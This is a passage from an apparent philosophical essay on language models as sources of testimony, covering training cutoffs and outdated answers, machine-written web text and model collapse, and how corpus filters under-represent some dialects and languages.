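These tests measure how well a model predicts old pages. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tested models' answers instead in *Set the Clock*. They wrote 20,148 questions whose answers had changed at least four times since 2000. Meta's Llama 2 had a training cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched those for 2019. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned it on answers that were correct in 2022, choosing questions it already had some chance of getting right. On other questions, its score against the 2022 answers rose by up to 62%, even though neither the training examples nor the questions mentioned a year. This suggests that the model had learned many of the newer facts in pretraining but was not using them.

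The year a model treats as the present can be more recent than its facts. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models openings such as "In 2021 there" and checked whether the next word was more likely to be "was" or one of "is" and "will". They took the year in which the past tense stopped being more likely as the model's implied present. Across 13 models without post-training, this year differed from the real cutoff by 0.85 years on average. For one of them, OLMo2-1B, the method from *Dated Data* gave October 2018, while the verb test gave 2023, the year its training data ended. This is probably because the verb test draws on sentences that state their own year, which old copies can't distort in the same way.

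In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) looked for the cutoff in more recent systems by asking them 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025. They told the models to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. They then used a statistical method to find the dates at which a model's answers suddenly got worse.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | When answers got worse | Declined to answer after the last drop |
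|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that models with two drops went through separate stages of training with different end dates. That may be right, but models from Anthropic, Google, Mistral and Moonshot all have a drop in February 2023. Four companies are unlikely to have ended a stage in the same month, so the questions may instead get harder at that point.

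Asking a model for its training cutoff doesn't reliably give the right date either. Grok-4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021. Many web pages mention that early versions of ChatGPT had a September 2021 cutoff, so GPT-OSS-120B may have been repeating a claim that was once true of other models.

### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

Some researchers choose an early cutoff on purpose. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) surveys these date-limited models, which include a series of twelve small ones with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. Economists and others want them for testing forecasts, since a model trained on an election's results can't really predict them.

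Two of the larger ones go back much further. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931.

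Both teams measured how much descriptions of historical events surprised their models:

bits per byte = total loss on the description / (ln 2 × its length in bytes)

For talkie, surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise around the cutoffs of several date-limited models, but none for a modern Llama model. They also tested whether the models could explain and date events. The conversational version of talkie got 34.5% of the events before its cutoff right and almost none of the later ones. TypewriterLM got only 6.2% of the earlier events right, so its failure on later ones is weaker evidence of a clean cutoff.

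Keeping later testimony out is hard. TypewriterLM had learned something about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to journals that began before 1913 and that library records listed under the year of their first issue. The developers, too, relied on testimony for the date of a text. An earlier version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one has learned some details of the Second World War.

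A modern model trained on text about 1913 is not a substitute for one whose training text ends in that year. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914 reproduced the style of the period much better than a present-day model, though less coherently. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained only on historical text were best at judging which answers were likely in a given period, but that commercial models were better at writing answers.

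A learner confined to one period's testimony can be well informed by the standards of that period and still be wrong about the present, because nothing in its corpus contradicts a claim that only later events made false. But TypewriterLM's corpus covers more than two centuries, and a great many ministers left office in that time. A careful reader of those books would expect the most recent ministers to be replaced too, even without knowing by whom.

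### False, or unjustified as well

Suppose Ines believes that Berg is minister. She leaves for a research station in Antarctica, where she gets no news, and Berg resigns the next morning. Her belief is now false, but nobody would call it unjustified on her first day there. After three years it is much harder to defend, even though she has heard nothing against it.

A rough calculation shows why. If ministers have a one in four chance of leaving office each year, the probability that the same person is still there after t years is

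0.75^t

The probability that Berg is still the minister is 0.75 after one year and about 0.42 after three. If a country has a one in 500 chance of moving its capital each year, the probability that the capital is unchanged after three years is 0.994. Ines can therefore keep her belief about the capital, but she should claim only that Berg was the minister when she left.

The passage of time can thus be a defeater for Ines even if she receives no news. An anti-reductionist can say that her default right to believe the reporter's claim ends when she ought to expect a change. A reliabilist can count the age of the information as part of the belief-forming process, since answers about ministers become less reliable each year.

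A model with fixed weights lacks what *Grounding Without Corrective Control* calls live answerability, so neither news of Berg's resignation nor a later retraction can update it. It also has no clock, but a recent corpus contains plenty of text about how people use language models. Even if nobody tells it the date, a model could infer from that text that its information is probably old, though not what has changed. For example, if developers release a model six months after its cutoff and people use it steadily for the following year, the average question comes a year after the cutoff.

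The model that answers "Berg" because of the 80 older documents is harder to defend. It resembles Ines if she had taken a bundle of newspapers to Antarctica, including 20 that named Dahl, and had believed whichever name appeared in more of them. The defeater was in the model's training data, so its answer is unjustified by most standards, and was already false on the day training ended.

### Whether models allow for the time that has passed

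Evidence is mixed on whether models without a search tool allow for the time that has passed since their training, and most of it comes from models that are no longer the strongest. When van Adrichem and colleagues asked post-trained models for the current year, the answers fell within a year of the end of their post-training data. The models evidently added little for the time they would spend in use.

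Developers can supply the date in the opening instructions, but this may change only part of the model's behaviour. After fine-tuning with such instructions, a small OLMo 2 model stated the supplied year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. The largest of the newer Qwen3.5 models in the study always stated the right year and got the tenses right for 53% of the years tested. Choosing the wrong verb after "In 2024 there" is a minor fault, and a model that does so might still allow for elapsed time when answering a real question.

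Models also give outdated answers to real questions. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with training cutoffs from 2022 to 2024 on who led governments, coached teams, chaired organisations or owned companies. When asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel, who had left before the model's training data ended, even though the year in the question showed that time had passed.

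The models' uncertainty was almost no help in identifying facts that had changed since training, but a probe of their internal activity ranked a changed fact above an unchanged one 83% to 95% of the time. The models can't have learned of changes that came after their training, so the probe may partly be detecting how often a post changes hands. Elbadry and colleagues argue that the probe's output depends on more than the question, because it differed for identical questions in models trained before and after a change. If they are right, the models contain evidence that a fact may be out of date, but their uncertainty barely reflects it.

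The refusals in *LLMLagBench* are more encouraging. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of questions about events after the last drop in its performance, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99%. But those models were allowed to say "I don't know", and they were being asked about events they hadn't learned about. A question about a minister is more dangerous because the model has already learned an old answer. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. It relied on older, less protective American standards and didn't mention that its information might be out of date. The European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, after the model's probable cutoff.

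Tests can also penalize models for giving current answers. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examined five widely used tests of factual accuracy and found that a considerable share of their questions had outdated reference answers.

One remedy is for the model to date its claims, as Ines does with the newspaper. Zhao and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 to state, before answering a question, which year its latest knowledge on that question came from. Of the versions they compared, it was the best at giving answers that had been correct in at least one year. But the stated year also has to be right. In *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025), eight models often named the current holder of a position but gave the wrong dates, and their scores on questions drawn from Wikipedia fell by 21.7% on average when the dates counted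 too.

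## Machine-written text and testimony without a witness

The reporter who wrote in 2019 that Anna Berg was health minister may have watched her take office or copied the news from someone who did. Philosophers usually expect testimony to start with such a witness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a chain of testimonial knowledge must lead back to a speaker who knows the fact directly, for instance by perception. That speaker might also have measured it or worked it out.

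Suppose a language model writes a web page about the ministry, using only what it learned from other pages, and a later model trains on the result. If the first model repeated the reporter's claim, the chain has one more link but still leads back to someone who saw Berg take office. If it made up a deputy minister, the chain begins with the model, and nobody observed the appointment. Both claims may appear in the same paragraph, in the same confident style.

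### What a chain can pass on

*Testimony, Transmission, and Safety* sets out the principle behind this worry, that testimony is a purely reproductive source of knowledge, so nobody can learn from it what no one in the chain ever knew. If nobody in a community could see, its members could talk about colours for centuries without learning the colour of anything. Lackey's creationist teacher is no exception, because the biologists behind her textbook knew the facts she taught.

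Jäger and Shackel argue that the principle is false, because a hearer who correctly updates her own partial belief can come to know something that no one in the speaker's chain knew. Suppose Ines has seen a lorry carrying barriers and thinks there is an 80% chance that the bridge is closed. Her neighbour tells her he thinks it is closed, though he isn't sure. He is four times as likely to think so when it is closed as when it is open. If his evidence is independent of hers, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. Perhaps that is enough for Ines to know that the bridge is closed, although neither of them knew before.

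This doesn't help with the invented deputy minister. The neighbour lacked knowledge but had evidence, whereas the model would have been just as likely to mention the deputy whether or not he existed.

A model can also state something new that is supported by evidence. Suppose one document in its corpus places a sea captain in Lisbon on 1 November 1755, and another gives that date for the great Lisbon earthquake. If the model writes that the captain was in Lisbon during the earthquake, it may be the first to connect the two facts, but people witnessed both of them.

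### Rumours and circular citation

People were repeating claims of unknown origin long before there were language models. Dentith (2013), in *Have You Heard?*, argues that we should treat rumours as a kind of justified belief, because the ordinary way people pass them on is generally reliable. He distinguishes this from rumour-mongering, in which someone spreads a rumour maliciously. His view is more plausible where people can check what they hear. If neighbours hear that the baker has closed his shop, some of them will walk past it, and the rumour will stop spreading if they see that it's open. A rumour about a distant minister is much less likely to be corrected this way, and a language model in training can't check any claim by going to look.

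Circular citation is harder to detect than a rumour because each claim seems to have a source. A journalist takes a date from an online encyclopedia, and an editor of the encyclopedia later cites the journalist's article for the same date. A reader who checks either one finds support in the other. In 2002, intelligence agencies made a similar mistake over forged documents about uranium from Niger, when reports with a common origin seemed to confirm each other. By the earlier calculation about witnesses, the extra reports should have added no weight to the claim.

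A language model can create circular sourcing without any citations. It learns a false date from a web page, a user publishes its answer, and the next model learns the date from both pages. An investigator could ask a journalist or an editor where they got the date, but an ordinary model usually can't identify its source.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

There is no such thing as "vegetative electron microscopy", but the phrase appears in scientific papers. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two unrelated accidents. When someone digitised two papers from the 1950s, the software read straight across the columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the next. Decades later, the phrase appeared in English captions and abstracts in two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019. This was probably a mistranslation of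 "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

By April 2025 the phrase had appeared in 22 papers. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that a Russian chemist noticed it in 2022 in a paper that Springer Nature later retracted, citing several concerns. Elsevier at first defended the phrase in one of its own papers. The journal's editor-in-chief accepted it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper had studied cellulose from bacteria. Elsevier eventually issued a correction.

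Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models had learned the phrase by giving them passages from the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced it, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The phrase also persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Snoswell and colleagues think the models most likely learned it from Common Crawl's copies of the web. Because the prompts came from the papers, the test doesn't show how often a model would use the phrase without them. It is also unproven that the phrase in later papers came from a model, though its spread in the 2020s fits that explanation.

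The two accidents produced the same words but differ as testimony. A researcher who mistranslated "scanning" had presumably looked at a sample through a scanning electron microscope, and so was a witness who used the wrong word. One publisher corrected a paper by changing "vegetative" to "scanning". The digitization error had no witness, because nobody wrote the phrase in the 1950s papers. A network trained on the text can't easily tell these cases apart, and developers who deleted every document containing the phrase would also delete the articles that explain the mistake.

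### How much of the web is machine-written

Researchers estimate the amount of machine-written text with detectors, programs that look for statistical signs of a model's style. Four recent studies used them on large samples of web pages:

- Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled newly published pages from the Internet Archive.
- Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by a marketing agency, covers articles and listicles from Common Crawl.
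- Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, sampled English pages of any age from Common Crawl.
- Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used Common Crawl too, but included all languages and corrected for the detectors' mistakes.

| Study | Pages counted | Share with AI writing or editing | Detector errors |
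|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, first half of 2025 | About 35% | None on texts over 50 words, in small tests |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% (mainly AI-written) | Flagged 1.4–1.8% of human articles; missed 0.1–2.0% of AI ones |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% | Flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages published since ChatGPT | 35% | As above |
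| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, August 2026 | 24% | Main detector missed about 27% of AI text in English and 64% in other languages |

The lower figures include old pages, which people almost certainly wrote. But this can't explain why Bestvater and colleagues found AI writing on 10% of English pages of all ages, while Visokay and colleagues put the figure for English-only pages at 33%. Both used the same open detector, Open Pangram. To correct for its errors, one can use the formula

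true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

With 10% of pages flagged, a false alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 72.5%, the true share of machine-written pages is about 13%, which still leaves most of the gap. Visokay and colleagues also excluded menus and pages with little text, and set the detector's threshold differently. These differences may explain some of the rest.

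Detectors also disagree about individual pages. Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center found that two versions of Pangram agreed on 96% of pages. Since most pages showed no sign of AI, the two would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.61.

A model's training corpus may contain a very different share of machine-written text from the web. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 29.5% of pages with .com addresses but only about 6% of those with .gov or .edu addresses, and developers can favour .gov and .edu pages. Filtering also helps, though imperfectly. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a search for pages made by Nepenthes, a program that feeds web crawlers randomly generated text. Common Crawl had captured 36 of these pages in two of its crawls, and one page had reached FineWeb,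 a public training corpus. That page included the words "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and FineWeb's language filter had classified it as English with 98.5% confidence.

These figures don't measure how much text lacks a witness, because a nurse who asks a chatbot to tidy her notes still witnessed what she describes, and people can make up stories without a chatbot. Dolezal and colleagues also had people check factual claims from pages published in different months, and found no significant link between the amount of AI text and the rate of false claims. They could have missed a modest effect, but the result counts against assuming that machine-written pages are mostly invention.

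### Fitting a curve to its own output

If models learn from earlier models' text, mistakes could build up over the generations. Researchers call this model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the idea famous with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. In the simplest example, someone fits a bell curve to N measurements, throws the measurements away, draws N new numbers from the curve, fits another curve to those, and so on.

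Suppose each fit estimates the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) by dividing the sum of the squared distances by N. The estimate will be slightly too low on average, because numbers in a sample lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give the size of this effect for a single fit, a factor of 1 − 1/N. Repeating the process multiplies these factors, so after t rounds

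expected variance = (1 − 1/N)^t × original variance

With 100 samples, about 37% of the variance remains on average after 100 rounds. A few runs that keep a wide spread by luck raise that average, and a typical run keeps only about 13%.

Statisticians often divide by N − 1 instead, which keeps the expected variance the same. The variance in a typical run still shrinks to about 36% of its starting value after 100 rounds, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) concludes that diversity eventually vanishes with probability one under repeated fitting.

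Rare testimony can be lost in a similar way. Suppose one of 100 documents mentions a village's lost chapel, and a model writes 100 new documents, each imitating an old one chosen at random. The chance that none of the new documents mentions the chapel is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If ten of the old documents had mentioned it, the chance would be about 0.003%. If no new document mentions the chapel, a later model trained only on those documents cannot learn about it.

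Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125M, on Wikipedia text, then trained successive versions, each on the output of the one before. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the later versions' perplexity on real text rose at first but then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first version. Later versions also produced text that the original would never have produced.

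Whether that counts as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, including error that grows without limit, loss of variance, loss of rare cases and the appearance of invented ones. OPT-125M collapsed by some of these definitions but not others. Loss of rare cases and invention matter most for testimony, because they remove claims that had witnesses and add claims that never did. The average error can stay fairly stable while both happen. *SynthSentry* (2026) likewise describes a gap between fluency and factual accuracy in language models trained this way, so fluent output is not evidence that the facts have survived.

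### Keeping the original text

In the bell-curve example, each round discards all earlier data, but developers don't have to delete old text when they add new text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that collapse, which they defined as error that grows without limit, no longer occurred when they added generated data to the real data instead of replacing it. In another paper, Schaeffer and colleagues regard keeping the old data as more realistic, though this is not quite independent support because the two papers share an author.

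Turgeman and Tirer show how much difference it makes for a bell curve. If the process starts with 100 real samples and never discards anything, the expected variance stays above 98% of the original, however many generated samples join the pool. But the curve can settle slightly away from the truth and stay there. For it to approach the truth, new real data must keep arriving, even if nobody can tell which data are real. The exact condition is that the sum over all rounds of

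(real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of the whole pool)

grows without limit. Suppose the original data and every new batch are the same size, so that the new batches make up 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of the pool when they arrive. If 1% of each batch is real, the sum is 0.01 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …), which has no limit, so the curve approaches the truth. If the real share of the batches also falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the sum is 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which stays below 1, and the curve settles in the wrong place.

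Progress can be very slow when most of each batch is generated. If less than half is generated, the error in the mean falls at the usual rate, so halving the mean squared error takes about twice as many rounds. If 90% is generated, halving it takes about 32 times as many.

*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a less encouraging result, a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its data grow. This doesn't contradict Turgeman and Tirer's result, because the two rest on different assumptions and concern different questions. Neither directly describes a language model trained on a mixture of web pages, books and code.

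The bell curve example also leaves out a problem with old events. A new real sample can come from anywhere on the curve, but new human writing is unevenly spread across subjects. People will write thousands of first-hand accounts of next year's elections but none of a smuggler's death in the 1780s. For a model to learn about that death, keeping the parish register matters much more than collecting new text.

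### Rewriting and checking

Developers also produce machine-written text on purpose. They may have a model rewrite a badly written web page as a clear explanation, then train another model on the result. If the rewrite is faithful, it keeps its connection to the original witness, as a translation does. Suppose each rewrite corrupts 2% of the claims on a page. One rewrite leaves 98% intact, while ten successive rewrites, each based on the last, leave about 82% (0.98^10). Ten separate rewrites of the original would each leave 98% intact, but together they would still count as roughly one witness, however different their wording.

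A program can check some machine-written text, which gives readers grounds to trust it without relying on a witness. A proof assistant checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs, of which 100 are correct, and the checker accepts every correct proof and 1% of the faulty ones. It accepts 109 proofs, and about 92% of those are correct. If the model wrote programs with the same success rate, and a weak set of tests accepted every correct program and 20% of the faulty ones, only about 36% of the accepted programs would be correct. The reliability of checked text therefore depends much more on the checker than on the model. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) cites work showing that a correction function can prevent collapse.

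An automated checker verifies only what is written in a form it can process. A formal proof may be sound even if the English sentence above it describes a different theorem. Proof assistants also cannot verify historical facts, such as the date of a treaty.

### Testimony, calculation or neither

Machine-written text falls into several kinds. A faithful rewrite passes on testimony, whether or not the model that wrote it can testify. A checked proof is closer to calculation, because its correctness doesn't depend on anyone's having reported it. Its grounds are also on the page, where a capable reader can follow them. The claim about the sea captain combines testimony and calculation, since it draws an inference from things that people reported. The claim about the invented deputy minister looks like testimony but is neither.

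On the view that testimony only reproduces knowledge, a later model can't gain knowledge from the sentence about the deputy, even if a man of that name happens to hold the post. Reliabilism doesn't require a witness, but it gives much the same result for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, because guesses about them are nearly always wrong. When facts follow a pattern, sound inference can be reliable enough to replace a witness.

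Machine-written text makes it harder for a reductionist to learn from agreement between sources, even on exact dates. People's mistakes about dates usually differ, but if software always picks a model's most probable answer, a thousand users who ask the same question can publish the same invented date. A reductionist has less trouble with checked proofs, provided she has reason to trust the checker.

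Burge's Acceptance Principle rests on the idea that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source. An anti-reductionist could say that this still holds for most machine-written text, because rational people wrote what the model learned from. That is a good reason to accept a faithful rewrite, but the people who wrote the corpus never presented the sentence about the deputy minister's appointment as true. If the principle covers that sentence at all, it is because someone published the page and so presented the sentence as true.

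Publication also matters on the assurance view, because a person who puts her name to a machine-written page takes responsibility for its claims. Her readers then have someone to challenge, even if she never checked the claims. But taking responsibility for a claim doesn't mean that anyone observed what it describes. Elsevier's editor-in-chief was willing to vouch for "vegetative electron microscopy", but that didn't show that anyone had ever performed it.

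## Whose testimony the corpus contains

The sentence about the deputy minister got into a corpus even though no witness was behind it. Corpora also lack the words of many real witnesses, either because nobody put them online or because developers' software discarded the page. If some groups' words are missing much more often than others', a model learns from a lopsided set of witnesses. Several writers consider that an injustice as well as a source of error.

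### Being disbelieved and lacking the words

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* defines epistemic injustice as a wrong done to someone in their capacity as a knower. The idea comes from Miranda Fricker (not Elizabeth Fricker, who wrote *Against Gullibility*). Miranda Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, discusses cases in which a hearer finds a speaker less credible because of prejudice about her identity.

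*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) gives the example of Flint, Michigan. After the city began taking its water from the polluted Flint River, residents reported that their tap water was discoloured and smelled of sewage. Officials dismissed the complaints until academic researchers found high levels of lead.

The other kind of epistemic injustice Miranda Fricker describes is hermeneutical injustice, in which a group lacks shared concepts for its experience. Its members then struggle to explain that experience to others, and sometimes to themselves, so even an unprejudiced listener may fail to understand them. Kay and colleagues give the example of transgender people in societies with little understanding of gender variance.

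Whether it is unjust to give someone little credibility depends on the reason. Hume told hearers to consider a witness's character, and Ines can fairly doubt a man because he has lied to her before, but she wrongs him if she doubts him because of his accent.

Kristie Dotson's *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011) describes two ways in which an audience can silence a speaker. In testimonial quieting, the audience fails to recognise her as someone who could know. In testimonial smothering, she withholds testimony because she expects people to misunderstand or ignore it. Smothering is very hard to detect in a corpus because it leaves no text. If the residents of Flint had stopped complaining about their water, a corpus would contain fewer complaints, and the water would seem to have improved.

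### Languages in the corpus

Common Crawl, whose copies of the web supply much of the text in training corpora, acknowledges that its data have always been biased towards English. It classifies pages by their main language using a program called CLD2, which can identify only 160 languages. Its statistics therefore can't list a page under any of the world's several thousand other languages.

Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* covers a 2026 crawl in which 122 of CLD2's language codes each accounted for less than 0.1% of pages. Gujarati had 0.0127%, although its roughly 65 million native speakers make up about 0.8% of the world's population. Amharic, with about 35 million, had 0.0046%. A program generated Keenable's report and the company hasn't reviewed it, so the figures need checking. The total in the title is especially doubtful, because the program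 could confirm speaker numbers for only seven of the 122 codes.

Estimates of how much of the web is in English also vary with the method. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* put English at 49.6% of websites in February 2026, down from 63.6% at the start of 2022. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026) found that 22% of pages in a sample of the million most visited sites were in English. OBDILCI's program is designed to account for sites in several languages. If a hotel offers the same pages in ten languages, a count that records only a site's main language may treat the whole site as English. OBDILCI reports that the result confirms its earlier predictions, so an independent count would be useful.

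A page's language doesn't show whose testimony it contains. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4, a public corpus of 365 million English pages from an April 2019 crawl. Google's patent site supplied more of its text than any other website. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, and many of those were probably machine translations. An English page can therefore contain what a Japanese inventor wrote. Pages are also translated from English, so a page in Gujarati may be a translation of an American one.

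### Whose pages the filters remove

Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the C4 pages that Dodge and colleagues sampled. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, although each has tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is a rough guide to where the writers live, since a Nigerian business may rent space on an American server.

C4's developers also discarded every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions. To see whose writing this removed, Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with a model built from tweets and US census data.

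| Dialect of English | Pages the word list removed | Share of the pages left in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | About 2% |

In a large sample of the pages removed by the word list, only about 31% were mainly sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics, and pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. C4 contained little African American English even before this filtering. Working backwards from the table, only about 0.11% of the original 395 million pages were in that dialect, so the word list is not the main reason for its scarcity. These estimates measure dialect, not writers' identities, and the model behind them was built from tweets and may misjudge longer texts.

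Quality filters, which keep pages that resemble text the developers consider good, have similar effects. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. They then examined how the average scores of 968 schools varied with location.

Each factor had a small effect, but the effects add up. Suppose one school is in an entirely urban area where 60% of adults have degrees and the median home is worth $400,000. Another is in an entirely rural area with 15% and $100,000. The regression predicts a gap between their average scores of

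0.069 × 1 + 0.059 × 0.45 + 0.010 × 2 ≈ 0.12

or 12 percentage points. Here the last term counts two halvings of the home value. The full set of factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so a school's location is a poor guide to the score of any one newspaper.

The filter also scored opinion pieces about five percentage points lower if they used first- or second-person pronouns. This is a problem in a corpus of testimony, because witnesses usually write in the first person.

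*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites whose creators had described themselves on an "about" page. The pages were probably all in English, but several filters gave low scores to those from Asia. CLD2, the program that Common Crawl uses to count languages, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Language detectors sometimes failed to recognise English that contained foreign names, and pages that mixed English with another language also scored lower.

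Quality filters tended to give lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations, though the relationship was weak. But the filters didn't consistently favour the more privileged. Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's scores and its gross domestic product, and individuals' pages generally scored higher than those of organisations.

These studies describe filters for models that are now several years old, and Lucy and colleagues point out that prominent commercial developers often don't document their filters well enough for anyone to test them. More recent work has dealt mainly with languages. *DCAD-2000* (2025) presents a corpus covering 2,282 languages, of which only 155 have a medium or large amount of text. It argues that cleaning rules with fixed thresholds, such as word-count limits, work badly across languages because typical values differ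 so much. Its method looks for anomalous documents instead, which should suit more languages but could still discard text by people who write differently from others in their language.

Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) introduces a test of language detectors on web text in 109 languages. According to Common Crawl, community members labelled more than 350,000 lines for it. The test can show which languages a detector misses, but not what a quality filter does to the pages the detector lets through.

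### The same airstrike in two languages

A model can answer the same factual question differently in different languages. Kay and colleagues describe a study by Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023), who asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes and varied only the language of the question. For a strike on alleged Kurdish militants, the average answer was lower in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. For Israeli strikes, the numbers were higher in Arabic than in Hebrew, and in one case the model was more likely to deny in Hebrew than in Arabic that the strike had happened.

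At most one of two different death tolls can be right, so this design reveals errors even when nobody knows the true number, though it doesn't show which answer is closer. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so its results are weak evidence of the size of the gap in current models.

Such a gap could arise in the same way that a model comes to give different answers in the style of an encyclopedia and in the style of a quiz forum. If 80 pages in one side's language report 10 deaths and 20 pages in the other side's language report 30, a network reaches its lowest loss by giving each side's figure in that side's language.

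Researchers can also keep the language fixed and ask models about different countries. The results are harder to interpret, because people may have written less about one country, or its published statistics may be less reliable. The amount of writing probably matters, since Calderon and colleagues found that models do worse on facts from rarely viewed Wikipedia pages than on those from popular ones. Gururangan and colleagues cite research showing that Wikipedia covers rural areas less fully than urban ones. Models may therefore know less about rural areas, but this is an inference from two separate findings.

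### Injustice by a model

Kay and colleagues describe four forms of epistemic injustice involving generative AI. In amplified testimonial injustice, a model repeats prejudices from its training data. In manipulative testimonial injustice, people use a model to discredit others. In generative hermeneutical ignorance, a model misrepresents a group because it lacks the concepts to understand the group's experience. In access injustice, a model gives some people worse information because of their language or identity, as in the airstrike example.

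Kay and colleagues' evidence for amplified injustice includes a 2023 test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. GPT-3.5 complied with 80 of 100 requests to write something based on a known falsehood, and GPT-4 with all 100. One falsehood was that grieving parents after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, were paid actors. The testers asked for these texts, so the results don't show that either model gave the parents less credibility than they deserved. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that the test only simulated misinformation. They are more worried that readers will trust a machine too much and believe it over the people it discredits.

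Their example of hermeneutical ignorance comes from the image generator Midjourney. When asked for group selfies from various periods of history, it gave Japanese feudal warriors and Native Americans the broad smiles of modern American snapshots. These cultures had their own ways of presenting themselves, so the gap in understanding was in the model. The same could happen with text. A group may have a precise word for an illness or a family relationship, but if its members wrote little of the corpus, a model may learn only how outsiders describe that illness or relationship.

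### When selection works like disbelief

Leaving someone out of a corpus is not the same as judging that she can't be believed, but the effect on a model can be the same. Suppose that 50 pages by residents say the town's water is unsafe and 50 by officials say it is safe. If the network can't tell the two groups apart, it gives each claim a probability of 0.5. Now suppose that a filter removes 42% of the residents' pages and 6.2% of the officials', the rates at which C4's word list removed African American and White-aligned English. The probability of the residents' claim falls to

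29 / (29 + 46.9) ≈ 0.38

A hearer who read all 100 pages but gave each resident only 62% of an official's weight would reach the same result. A second filter with the same bias would lower the probability to 0.28.

The weighting alone isn't a testimonial injustice, which also requires prejudice. A word list can't be prejudiced, but the people who compiled it or chose to use it could be. According to Kay and colleagues, Miranda Fricker's account also covers power embedded in cultural norms and material inequalities. A developer who didn't know about the effect on African American English may have made an innocent mistake. It is harder to excuse one who has read Dodge and colleagues' figures and keeps the list without evidence that it makes the corpus more accurate.

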